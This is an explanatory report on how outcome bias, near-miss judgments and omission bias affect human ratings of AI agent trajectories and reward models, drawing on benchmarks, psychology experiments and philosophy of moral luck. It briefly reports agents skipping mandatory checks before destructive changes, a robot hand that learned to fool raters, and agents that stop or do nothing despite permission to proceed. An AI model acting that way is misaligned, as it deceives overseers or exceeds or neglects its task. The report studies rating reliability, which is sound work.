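# Outcome bias and near-miss judgments in human ratings of agent behavior

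## How agents are rated, and three kinds of action that test the raters

AI agents are computer programs, usually with a language model at their core, that carry out tasks over many steps with little human supervision. People rate what these agents do, both to measure how good they are and to train them further. The raters are judging decisions made under uncertainty, and psychologists have known for decades that people make predictable errors in such judgments. They give too much weight to outcomes, count a narrow escape as a success, and judge harm done by acting more harshly than harm allowed by not acting. If the raters of AI agents make the same errors, developers who train on their ratings may reward luck instead of good judgment.

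### From a record of actions to a training signal

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt while it works through tasks whose steps have uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment, for instance by creating files. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers give a model access to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and the agent uses them to pursue a goal that a user has often put in ordinary language. The uncertainty makes rating hard. An agent that deletes a file or restarts a server often cannot predict the result, so it can make a bad choice that happens to cause no harm.

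A *trajectory* is the step-by-step record of what an agent saw and did, and a *segment* is part of a trajectory. In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge computer-using agents, a trajectory consists of the task instruction followed by a series of steps, each with a screenshot, the agent's thought and its action. The trajectories in *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, averaged 55 steps and ran up to 149. A person needed between 5 and 20 hours to label one.

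A *rater* is a person who scores or compares an agent's actions, and raters work in several formats. For *OSReward*, three people independently marked each run as a pass or a fail, and a further review settled their disagreements. Wang and colleagues had annotators label each step with the subgoal it aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. Raters can also give a number on a scale or make a *pairwise comparison*, choosing the better of two trajectories. Comparisons are popular because people find it hard to use an absolute scale consistently, and Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) cite this difficulty in *PADMÉ* as a reason to collect preferences instead of scores. But a comparison carries at most about one bit of information, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*,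 so a rater who slightly prefers one trajectory gives the same answer as a rater who strongly prefers it.

Ratings become a training signal by way of a *reward model*: a model trained on ratings or comparisons to predict how much people would approve of a behavior, which developers then use to train the agent. The whole method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into three steps:

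1. Developers sample behavior from the model they want to train and collect people's ratings of it.
2. They fit the reward model, adjusting it until its scores reproduce the ratings as closely as possible. With pairwise comparisons, this means pushing the score of the preferred trajectory above the score of the other.
3. They train the agent by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which behavior that earns a high score becomes more likely. The reward model supplies the scores.

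In practice, developers repeat this loop. They use a reward model because, for many real tasks, writing a correct reward function is as hard as solving the task itself, and paying human raters to score every training attempt would cost too much (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024, *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*).

As a result, the training process has access only to a forecast of the raters' approval, not to their reasons. Casper and colleagues describe an example in which raters watched a robot hand in two-dimensional images and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object instead of towards the object, because the raters couldn't tell the difference in the images.

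Casper and colleagues also write the rating process as a formula, *y* = *f*(*H*, *x*, *ε*), where *y* is the rating, *H* the human, *x* the behavior being rated and *ε* random noise. The noise is less of a problem because it tends to average out over enough ratings. A habit that most raters share, such as giving higher ratings to whatever ended well, is part of *f*, so collecting more ratings of the same sort only helps the reward model reproduce the habit more exactly.

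### The decision and its result

*Decision quality* is how good a choice was given what the agent knew or could have found out when it chose. The result is what happened afterwards. Chance can give a good choice a bad result or a bad choice a good one. A rater who has read the whole trajectory knows the result, which the agent did not know when it chose.

Agent developers already split their ratings in a similar, though not identical, way. In *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated businesses, the outcome check covers only the final state of the business records. An agent that files the right dispute for a bank customer passes this check even if it skipped the disclosures that should have come first. A separate grader assesses the process. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built an automatic judge for web-browsing agents. In *The Art of Building Verifiers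 for Computer Use Agents*, they also call for two verdicts, one on how well the agent carried out the task and one on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product and then runs into a login wall gets full marks for process and a fail for outcome.

Raters agree less on process than on outcome, although process is closer to decision quality. Rosset and colleagues had pairs of people independently rate 103 web tasks. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57 for outcome. For process, it was 0.45 for a yes-or-no verdict and 0.36 when the researchers derived the verdict from a finer score. Wang and colleagues report much higher agreement on their step labels, between 0.85 and 0.99. Their annotators had more training, but the question was probably also easier. Annotators can mostly see on the screen whether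 a step advanced a subgoal, whereas judging whether an agent acted well depends on what it could have known. Very reliable ratings can therefore still contain little information about decision quality.

*Outcome bias* means rating the same decision, made on the same information, higher after a good result than after a bad one. In 1988, the psychologists Baron and Hershey published a classic case in which a physician goes ahead with a risky heart operation. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, repeated it. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents rated the physician's decision 1.66 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. The stated risk of death was 8% in the successful version and only 2% in the fatal one, so the decision in the fatal version should have been rated higher.

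A *near-miss* is an event that could easily have caused harm but by chance did not. The term as used here excludes almost-won bets and almost-correct answers. People who audit agent logs use it more narrowly. *PolicyGuide* (2026) uses it for a change that an agent made to the records without first making a check that policy required, in a run that passed. Some of those changes could easily have caused harm, but others may have carried almost no risk, so a count of skipped checks does not measure near-misses in the wider sense.

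*Omission bias* means judging harm that comes from not acting as less wrong than equal harm that comes from acting.

Developers know that raters are fallible. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that RLHF treats the preferences people express as a guide to what they intend, though biased preferences may not reflect their intent. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind list biases that could sway raters, including risk aversion, myopia and a tendency to favor whatever comes first or last. Their list, which they do not present as complete, includes neither outcome bias nor omission bias.

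### A full disk

An example with made-up numbers shows where these biases would do damage. An agent has to clear a full disk on a server, and finishing the job is worth 10. Somebody may need some of the files that look like leftovers. The agent has three options.

The agent can delete without checking. This has a 90% chance of going well, which yields 10, and a 10% chance of destroying something important, which yields −100. The expected value, meaning the average result over many repetitions, is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.

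It can check first and then delete. The check uses up a little time, and the agent gets a certain 8.

The agent can also do nothing. There is an 80% chance that the disk holds out and the result is 0, and a 20% chance that the server fails and the result is −20. The expected value is 0.2 × (−20) = −4.

In a second situation, another program has already started a faulty deletion that would cause a loss of 100 if it finished. The agent stops it. By then part of the data is gone, a loss of 20, but the agent had no better option.

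Three of these cases represent the kinds of action that raters find hardest to judge. An unchecked deletion that succeeds is *risky but lucky*, meaning that it had a poor expected result but happened to end well. Doing nothing is *cautious but passive*, which means stopping or declining to act when a safe and useful action was available. Interrupting the faulty deletion is *damage-limiting*, since it accepts a smaller loss to prevent a larger one. The checked deletion is the standard for ordinary good work. In the table, doing nothing also ends well, as it does four times out of five.

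| What the agent did | Result | Expected value of the choice | Expected value of the best choice | Distance from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted without checking, and got away with it | 10 | −1 | 8 | 9 |
| Checked, then deleted | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Did nothing, and the disk held out | 0 | −4 | 8 | 12 |
| Cut off the faulty deletion | −20 | −20 | −20 | 0 |

The lucky deletion ranks first by result, and the damage-limiting action ranks last. The order changes when the actions are ranked by regret, reward-learning researchers' term for distance from the best available choice. The damage-limiting action and the checked deletion then tie for first, the lucky deletion comes third and doing nothing comes last. The two rankings agree on only two of the six possible pairs and give opposite orders for three. In the remaining pair, the checked deletion and the damage-limiting action, the decisions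 were equally good but the results differ by 28 points.

The distances depend on the assumption that a 10% chance of losing 100 is exactly as bad as a certain loss of 10. A more cautious judge might rank doing nothing above the unchecked deletion, because doing nothing can lose at most 20, so the order of the bottom two is debatable. For anyone who does not actively prefer risk, the checked deletion keeps its place and the rankings still conflict.

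Even a careful rater who judges by results can rate an unchecked deletion above a checked one. Out of 100 unchecked deletions, about 90 will score a 10, each higher than the 8 that checking earns. The trajectory of a successful run shows a cleared disk but not the one-in-ten chance of disaster, which the rater has to infer from knowledge of servers and files. If a reward model is trained on all 100 runs, how much the ten disasters offset this error depends on how training combines the ratings.

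Agents do behave like the one in the example. *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents against written procedures, breaks down 10,895 failed checks. In 58% of them, the agent never made a call that the manual required. Usually, it changed something without first doing a lookup the manual called for.

How a rater should judge this depends largely on the instructions. Under the criteria in *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe agent behavior, skipping a mandatory check before a destructive or irreversible operation makes a run unsafe, regardless of how the run ends. Rosset and colleagues' scoring rules count skipped steps as avoidable mistakes and grade each criterion by whether the agent's actions were reasonable given the information it had at that point. But when a task is under-specified and the agent makes assumptions without asking, it loses process marks only if the assumptions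 lead to errors, so a lucky guess goes unpenalized even on the process score. By contrast, an agent that stops at a critical point despite having permission to continue fails on both process and outcome.

Under the guidelines that Wang and colleagues gave their annotators, verification "generally does not count" as progress unless it turns up a mistake or changes what the agent does next. In the checked deletion, a check that finds every file safe to delete would therefore usually get no credit, although it is the only difference between a good decision and a lucky one. The guidelines suit their purpose, which is to measure how far an agent gets through a task, but a developer who reused such labels as a reward would encourage agents to skip the check.

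Few studies have directly tested raters of AI agents for these biases, so it is hard to say how people would rate the four cases, instructions aside. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) came close to such a test. People who got better results while working with an AI agent rated it as more able, more benevolent and higher in integrity than people who got worse results with the same agent, even though the users' own behavior caused the difference in results. In the game-based experiment of *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), participants who saw results only after a series of steps often could not identify which decision had caused a failure, and struggled to tell which AI agent's advice to adjust. Participants in both experiments were using the agents themselves, whereas raters judge a stranger's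 trajectory against a set of guidelines.

Much of the other evidence concerns people judging people, and its weaknesses vary by kind, so this report covers each kind separately. Theory can settle when a result should change a rating, which data can't show. Controlled experiments can hold a decision fixed and vary only its result, usually in a short written case. Field records involve real stakes, but luck and skill are harder to separate in them. Studies that ask people to judge a machine test whether they judge it as they would a person. Preference data and audits of agent logs are closest to the ratings that train agents, but researchers seldom collected them with these biases in mind.

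## Theory: when a result should change a rating

A result should change a rating only if it gives the rater new information about the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, built a test for bias on this idea. They distinguish actor information, which only the decision maker has at the time of the choice; judge information, which only the rater has; and joint information, which both have. The result is normally judge information. If there is no actor information, the rater already knows everything that went into the choice, so the result can't add to that knowledge. A rating that still changes with the result is then biased.

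Lower ratings after failures therefore don't prove bias, because the raters may have inferred something they hadn't been told. Baron and Hershey ruled this out in their experiments by giving participants all the relevant information. Hershey and Baron later criticized other research on judging by outcomes for failing to establish a bias. In response, *Judgment by Outcomes* (Lipshitz, 1995) argues that psychologists can study the habit without settling whether it is a bias.

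### Results as evidence

Suppose a rater thinks an agent is equally likely to be careful, in which case it fails 1% of the time, or careless, in which case it fails 10% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a result justifies:

odds of "careful" after the result = odds before × P(result | careful) / P(result | careless)

A success multiplies the odds that the agent is careful by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, which raises the probability from 50% to 52%. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.01/0.10, or 0.1, which lowers the probability from 50% to 9%. It would take about 24 successes to offset one failure. So a rater who knows little about an agent is right to mark it down sharply after a failure, but a rater who becomes much more confident after one success is overreacting. Baron and Hershey suspect that people give results too much weight even when results are relevant.

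The calculation changes once the rater has read a trajectory in which the agent deleted files without checking them. The rater now knows the choice was careless, so the odds of "careful" are zero, and multiplying them by 1.1 makes no difference. Most real cases lie somewhere in between. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), people reflexively equate a bad outcome with a bad decision after an accident, although an analysis may show that the decisions were entirely appropriate. Baron and Hershey accept this reflex as a reasonable first guess for someone who knows only the outcome. It is an error to keep that guess after an analysis has shown that the decisions were appropriate.

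People can also learn from a result about the odds they will face next time. In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a player wins $20 by drawing a red card from either an ordinary deck, which is half red, or a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. A player who draws red from the mystery deck should raise their estimate of how many red cards it holds. If every proportion seemed equally likely at first, the chance of another red is now two in three. Switching to the ordinary deck after winning with the mystery deck is therefore a worse choice than switching after losing with it. But the first draw doesn't affect whether it was sensible to choose the mystery deck initially.

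A deletion that destroys something important can teach an agent that apparent leftovers on the server are often still in use. The agent deserves a lower rating if it ignores that lesson next time. Whether it deserves a lower rating for the first deletion depends on what it could have found out beforehand. A failure makes a missing check hard to overlook, but the agent could have made the same check in the runs that went well, so skipping it should lower the rating equally in both cases.

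All of this applies equally to AI agents, but the amount of actor information differs. A physician leaves no full record of what went into a decision, while an agent's trajectory leaves out mainly what the model learned in training. Results should therefore affect ratings of agents less than ratings of professionals, provided raters read the trajectory closely. Few have time to do that when it is long, and for a rater who skims, the result is fair evidence about the unread steps. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. Training on human approval can produce a similar problem, as with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object. A rater who suspects this has a good reason to check the final state of the server instead of trusting the agent's account of it.

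### Near-misses as evidence

Suppose a dangerous setup, say an agent with broad deletion rights and no backups, produces near-misses in 30% of runs, and a safe setup produces them in 3%. If a rater starts out thinking the two setups equally likely, one near-miss raises the probability that the setup is dangerous to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.03), or 91%. A near-miss should therefore make the rater much less confident that the setup is safe. A rater who records the same run as an ordinary success will instead become slightly more confident.

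Safety engineers use near-misses as warnings. The National Academy of Engineering calls them important sources of information about what precedes accidents, and high-hazard industries, where accidents are rare but disastrous, have developed methods for collecting them. Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri (2014), in *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis*, use such data in a Bayesian model to estimate the risk of major accidents, which are too rare for conventional statistics. The reason the harm didn't happen also matters. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* describes a distinction between "resilient" near-misses, in which good work prevented the accident, and "vulnerable" ones, in which luck did. The same event can often be seen either way. If an agent's own check caught the error, the run is evidence of care and doesn't count as a near-miss in the sense used here.

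There is a serious argument that near-misses should reassure us. Grilo (2024), in *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely*, compares the hypothesis that high-risk years end in catastrophe 50% of the time with the hypothesis that they do so only 5% of the time. Twenty high-risk years without a catastrophe are about 375,000 times as likely under the 5% hypothesis. Grilo concludes that the more near-misses people have lived through, the less likely the next high-risk year is to end in catastrophe.

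The arithmetic is right, but it covers only one of the two factors in the chance of harm, which are how often a dangerous situation arises and how often such a situation ends in harm. A near-miss is evidence that the first rate is high and the second is low. Suppose dangerous situations arise in either 40% or 4% of runs and end in harm either 50% or 5% of the time, with all four combinations equally likely at the start. The chance of harm on the next run is then just over 6%. One near-miss raises it to 7.5%, and a second in a row brings it back to just under 6%. A long string of near-misses can therefore lower the estimated risk for someone who had no idea how often danger turns into harm. If the rater already knows that rate, as in the disk example, where one unchecked deletion in ten destroys something important, a near-miss can only be evidence that the setup is more dangerous than it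 seemed. Even where Grilo's argument holds, near-misses are reassuring only about the environment, and the agent deserves no credit for getting into danger.

### Moral luck

Bayes' rule covers what a result reveals. Philosophers also disagree about whether a result can matter when it reveals nothing. Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* introduces the problem with Thomas Nagel's case of two reckless drivers who drive in the same way, only one of whom kills a pedestrian. Many people blame that driver more. Yet they also find it plausible that people can be morally assessed only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors under their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls this the Control Principle. Moral luck exists if it is nevertheless correct to judge the unlucky driver more harshly.

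Nagel thought the problem of moral luck had no solution. Luck affects how things turn out, the circumstances people face, their character and the causes that led them to act. If we disregard everything that luck affects, we have nothing left to judge. Hartman describes two corrupt judges, only one of whom is ever offered a bribe. Similarly, an agent that would delete files without checking has the same clean record as a careful agent if it never meets a full disk. Some philosophers want to judge people by what they would have done in other circumstances, but their critics doubt that there is always a fact about what someone would have done. A developer can often find out what an AI agent would do in a situation by running copies of it there many times.

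Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "moral luck", described a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which differs from a bystander's sorrow and may include a wish to make amends. Williams also imagined an artist who leaves his family to pursue his art, and argued that success could justify the decision. In a later postscript, he accepted that morality, as Kant understood it, excludes luck. He concluded that morality is not the supreme value, and that the wider question of how to live must allow for luck.

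The best-known defense of the Control Principle is the epistemic argument, which applies Bayes' rule informally. People rarely know how committed a would-be murderer was, and success is some evidence of commitment. If they knew that two attempts differed only in outcome, they would judge them the same. Experiments by Kneer and Machery, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, support this. Participants who compared two cases that differed only in outcome tended to blame both agents equally. Those who saw only one case gave more blame after a worse outcome, almost entirely because they inferred more negligence.

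Other critics separate the judgments that results affect from those they don't. Michael Zimmerman holds that someone who attempts murder and succeeds is responsible for more things than someone who fails, but not responsible to a higher degree. David Enoch gives the example of a basketball coach choosing a player to take the last shot. People can judge the choice by the probabilities the coach had, whether or not the shot goes in. According to Enoch, how well someone acted in their circumstances also predicts their future behavior better than a single outcome does. Raters therefore have a strong reason to consider how well an agent acted in its circumstances, since developers use ratings to shape what it does next.

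Michael Moore, who defends moral luck, points out that people feel more guilt when they cause harm and more resentment towards those who succeed in causing it. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. Margaret Urban Walker argues that people who accepted responsibility only for what they control would make undependable friends. Both arguments concern guilt, resentment and mutual reliance among people, so it is unclear how far they apply to software. Even if they succeed, they show only that results affect blame. The question of whether a choice was good, given what the agent could know, is closer to the one about Enoch's coach, and the case for ignoring the result is much stronger there.

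### Judging, blaming and punishing

Someone can consistently judge two acts equally wrong and still punish one of them more. Judging an act wrong requires only a standard for the act. According to Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), blaming an agent requires knowing the relevant norms, seeing the agent violate one, and inferring the mental states behind the behavior. But an organism that can't reason about other minds could still punish.

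There can also be reasons specific to punishment for taking results into account. Baron and Hershey think it generally makes sense to punish more severely when the consequences are worse, because it is hard to establish what the actor knew, and the damage is a clue to how negligent the actor was. Such a rule may also set a clearer precedent. US law usually punishes murder more harshly than attempted murder, but the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute, prescribes the same punishment for an attempt and a completed crime for at least some offenses.

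In training, a reward works more like punishment than like blame, since it changes behavior without any assumption about mental states. Rewarding results can even teach the right lesson, because over many runs of the disk example, unchecked deletions earn less on average than checked ones. But this works only with enough runs, as 20 unchecked deletions in a row have a 12% chance of causing no disaster. It also requires scores that let one disaster cancel ten successes, which a five-point scale doesn't easily allow. A developer may therefore have good reasons to reward measured results, but those reasons don't apply to a rater who was asked how good the decision was.

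### Acting and not acting

Researchers also dispute whether omission bias is a mistake. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) grants that people usually have good reasons to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. Someone who fails to act may not have known about the danger. Acts usually take more effort and show stronger or more malicious intentions. And when people know that others may not help them, they look out for themselves, which is sometimes the most efficient way to prevent harm. Spranca and colleagues call the harsher judgment a bias only if it persists after the experimenter has made knowledge, intentions and consequences equal and the difference in effort trivial.

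Many philosophers think that doing harm differs from allowing it even then. Causation doesn't seem to explain the difference, because people who fail to prevent harm can also seem to cause it. For example, someone who never waters their houseplants seems to cause the plants' death, and most current theories of causation imply the same, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains.

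A more promising defense appeals to rights and permissions. Philippa Foot argued that rights against interference are generally stronger than rights to aid. Warren Quinn supported this by arguing that people's bodies would in effect belong to the community if others could injure them whenever the total benefit was large enough. Fiona Woollard argues that owning anything, including your body, requires both that others not harm it and that you be free not to use it for their benefit, even if harm follows.

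James Rachels tried to refute such views with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him drown. Most people see no moral difference between them. Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify a harm. Neither man has any justification, so they can be equally bad even though killing is normally harder to justify than letting die.

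Baron (1994) gives the consequentialist reply in *Nonconsequentialist decisions*. A girl has a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from a disease, and a vaccine would prevent it but has a 5 in 10,000 chance of killing her. She has every reason to want others to follow a rule that gets her vaccinated, and so does anyone who might be in her place. If someone refuses to vaccinate her because they don't want to cause harm by acting, she bears twice the risk of death. Baron suspects that contrary intuitions, including those of philosophers, come from applying a useful rule too broadly. Harmful acts are usually more intentional than harmful omissions, and people go on treating them as worse even when the intentions are the same.

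The vaccine is a favorable case for Baron because one person bears both risks. Under Quinn's theory, a person has a protected say over her own body, so a girl who wants the vaccine can accept the risk. The two views conflict when acting moves the harm to somebody who hasn't agreed to it.

A role can make it wrong to stand by. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) describe a view in the literature that each social role has its own norms, so people may judge the same behavior differently depending on who performed it. They cite *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996), in which participants blamed a superior much more than an employee for the same harmful action. Foot observed that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. An agent that accepts a task and then does nothing is in a similar position.

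The rights-based defense only partly applies to machines. Frances Kamm points out that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can, so reasons based on the victim still apply. Reasons based on the agent's own point of view might not, because a machine may have no experiences. Similarly, an AI agent has no body or savings to protect, which weakens Woollard's case for a permission to allow harm. Woollard thinks how the distinction applies to designers and users of machines depends partly on conventions that don't exist yet.

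### What the views imply for the full disk

A rater who accepts the Control Principle and has read the whole trajectory should give an unchecked deletion the same low rating whether it succeeded or failed. If the rater can't tell whether the agent had grounds to think the files were safe, then by Bayes' rule the rater may give a slightly higher rating after a success and should give a much lower one after a failure. If the log shows that an important file survived only by chance, the rater should also trust the setup less. Moore would blame the agent more if data had been lost, but nothing in Moore's argument makes a lucky deletion better than a checked one. Only Williams's example of the artist supports the idea that success can justify a gamble, and it concerns a life's work, not a task like clearing a disk.

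A consequentialist who follows expected values ranks doing nothing (−4) below the unchecked deletion (−1), even when the disk keeps working. A rater who follows Foot or Quinn may reverse that order if the files belong to people who never agreed to the risk. That reason doesn't apply if the person who ordered the cleanup owns all the files and accepts the risk, and the agent's assigned task is a reason against doing nothing in any case. Both raters would rank the checked deletion above the other two options, so their disagreement matters mainly when a rater has to compare a passive run with a reckless one.

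A consequentialist rater would give the agent full marks for interrupting the faulty deletion, because this limits the loss to 20 instead of 100. A rater who holds the rights-based view would agree, since the other program did the harm. But *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2020) points out that overriding somebody else's decision has drawbacks. It can weaken lines of authority or break rules that are worth keeping, and the other party may have known something the intervener didn't. The rater should therefore check whether the agent had good evidence of a fault and the authority to step in. The two raters would disagree if the agent had to destroy one user's data, worth 20, to save another user's, worth 100. The consequentialist would still approve, while a rater who follows Quinn would want a much stronger justification than the difference of 80.

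## Experiments on the same decision with different results

In five experiments with undergraduates, Baron and Hershey kept a decision and the information behind it the same and varied only the result. Later researchers have repeated the test with larger samples, with moral judgments and with real money.

### Surgery and roulette

The first experiment had only 20 participants, each of whom rated 15 medical decisions. In the best-known case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that keeps him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Participants were told to rate the thinking behind the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). They gave the physician an average of 0.85 when the operation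 succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across the seven pairs of matching cases, the average gap was 0.70 points.

Participants rated the successful version higher in only 44% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and both the same in 46%. Each participant rated both versions, spaced well apart, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether results should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet those seven still rated successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had rated successes higher.

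A medical case always leaves room for doubt about what the physician knew, so another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. Forty people rated choices between these gambles and, in most cases, a guaranteed sum of money, using a scale from −30 to 30. Participants also learned what would have happened if the person had chosen differently.

| The choice | Gambled and won | Gambled and lost | Took the sure sum; gamble would have won | Took the sure sum; gamble would have lost |
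|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $300, or a sure $200 | 7.5 | −6.5 | 9.3 | 15.1 |
| 50% chance of $200, or a sure $100 | 3.0 | −8.9 | 12.4 | 18.1 |
| 10% chance of $200, or a sure $20 | 2.1 | −4.2 | 8.7 | 14.6 |

Participants rated every gamble higher when it won. They also gave lower ratings to people who took the sure sum if the gamble would have paid off, so outcome bias can affect judgments of cautious choices too.

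Participants rated lucky gamblers above unlucky ones, but in all three rows of the table they still rated the lucky gambler below the person who took the sure sum. They did so even in the first row, where the gamble was worth $240 on average and the sure sum was only $200. However, these participants could see the odds and both options, whereas a trajectory usually shows only the option the agent took.

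Baron and Hershey suspected that a result affects how people judge a decision by drawing attention to the arguments it confirms. A death on the operating table, for instance, would make the risk of death seem a stronger objection to surgery. They tested this by asking 41 people to rate both the decisions and the importance of such arguments. When a physician had chosen surgery, participants gave more weight to the arguments for it after a success. When the patient had made the choice, or when the decision concerned a diagnostic test, the result barely changed these weights. Outcome bias still appeared in those cases, so attention can explain only part of the effect.

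### A larger replication

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 online participants. They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Each participant read about either a success or a failure (separate evaluation), rather than both, as in the original study (joint evaluation). Participants had to correctly answer questions about the death rate and the result before rating the decision.

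The average rating of the physician's decision was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 for the same cases in 1988. If ratings followed a bell curve, a *d* of 1.10 would mean that 78% of the time, a random person who read about a success gave a higher rating than a random person who read about a failure.

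Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes from the two designs too closely, and they tested only one case. But the raw gap for the physician also grew, from 0.90 to 1.36 points, as one would expect if participants could no longer repeat an earlier answer. Most people did not condemn the unlucky physician, since the average rating stayed above zero. Participants disagreed more about the decision after a failure (a spread of 1.55 points) than after a success (0.84).

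Unlike the students in the original 1988 study, most participants in the replication said that results should count. The average answer was above 4 in every group on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and only 44 people answered below the midpoint. Those 44 still rated successes 0.75 points higher than failures, breaking their own rule as the students had. Some of the other participants may have meant only that a result is useful evidence about a decision, which is often true. Even so, a developer who tells raters to ignore results may be asking them to apply a standard that they don't share.

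Aiyer and colleagues also found that participants held decision makers more responsible for successes than for failures, with average ratings of 6.01 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale. The researchers had expected the opposite. When a choice turned out well, participants were also more likely to think that most people would have made it. In an exploratory analysis, this belief accounted for about 15% of the outcome effect.

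### Moral judgments, and seeing both endings

Raters of AI agents often have to say whether an action was acceptable, which is closer to a moral judgment than to a judgment of someone's reasoning. According to Kneer and Machery's *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Gino, Moore and Bazerman (2009) found that results affected judgments of how ethical an act was about as much as they affected blame and punishment. The effect was smaller among participants who had been prompted to think analytically.

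Kneer and Machery found larger differences between kinds of judgment. In their main case, a mother leaves her two-year-old beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. She returns to find him either drowned or still standing where she left him. In one group, 196 people each read one version, and in another, 95 people each read both.

| Judgment | Effect of the result (*d*), one version seen | Effect of the result (*d*), both versions seen | Share who rated both mothers the same |
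|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong the act was | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| How blameworthy she is | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| How impermissible the act was | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
| How much punishment she deserves | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

Joint evaluation reduced the effect on every judgment, partly because seeing both versions makes it obvious that the mothers differ only in luck. A substantial effect on punishment remained. When Kneer and Machery asked people about luck in the abstract, about three quarters said that it should make no difference to wrongness, blame or permissibility, but only just over half said so about punishment. Punishment also serves purposes such as deterrence, so people may think it reasonable for results to affect it.

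The other reason is that people think an accident was more likely if they know it happened. Among 566 people who read only one version, those who read about the drowning put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, and the others put it at 47%. Those who read about the drowning judged the mother more harshly because they thought she should have known about the danger, although they did not think she had actually known more about it. Psychologists call this tendency to see an event as more likely once it has happened *hindsight bias*. Someone who sees two identical situations side by side has no reason to give them different odds.

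People who see both versions may rate them similarly just to be consistent. The fatal version always came first in this experiment, so participants could have chosen a rating for the unlucky mother and repeated it for the second version. The pattern was similar in a variant where 140 people read a single story and imagined two endings. This makes the order a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a wish for consistency.

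Kneer and Skoczeń compared several ways to reduce the effect in ten experiments with 2,043 people (*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, 2023). In their main case, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she spends the flood-protection money on new kitchens for them. Either nothing happens, or a flood kills a worker and his two children. The table shows how the result affected two judgments.

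| What participants saw or did | Blame (*d*) | Punishment (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| One ending only (two samples) | 0.70 and 0.94 | 1.18 and 1.22 |
| Estimated the odds of a flood before learning the ending | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Both endings side by side, one for each of two farmers | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Two possible endings, then learned which one happened | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| One ending, plus an expert's statement that the chance of a flood was 5% | 0.38 | 0.63 |

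Estimating the odds first helped least. When Kneer and Skoczeń pooled these results with those from a second case, about a driver who speeds through an intersection, estimating first did not significantly reduce the effect on blame, while the other methods reduced the effect on both judgments. The expert's statement almost entirely removed the difference in perceived odds, although more than half of the participants still put the chance of a flood above the stated 5%. In the driver's case, the expert's statement reduced the effect on punishment only from *d* = 1.45 to 1.12.

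### Experiments with real payments

People might be more careful when their judgment costs someone money. *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) tested this with 180 people, in 30 pairs for each of three versions of a game. In the main version, one player splits $10 by choosing and rolling one of three dice. The selfish die gives the roller all the money on four of its six faces, an even split on one and nothing on the other. The second die is weighted toward an even split, and the third toward giving everything away. The other player can then add or subtract up to $9 from the roller's earnings, at no personal cost. Because each die can produce any of the three results, a player who chooses the fair die can still end up with a selfish split by accident.

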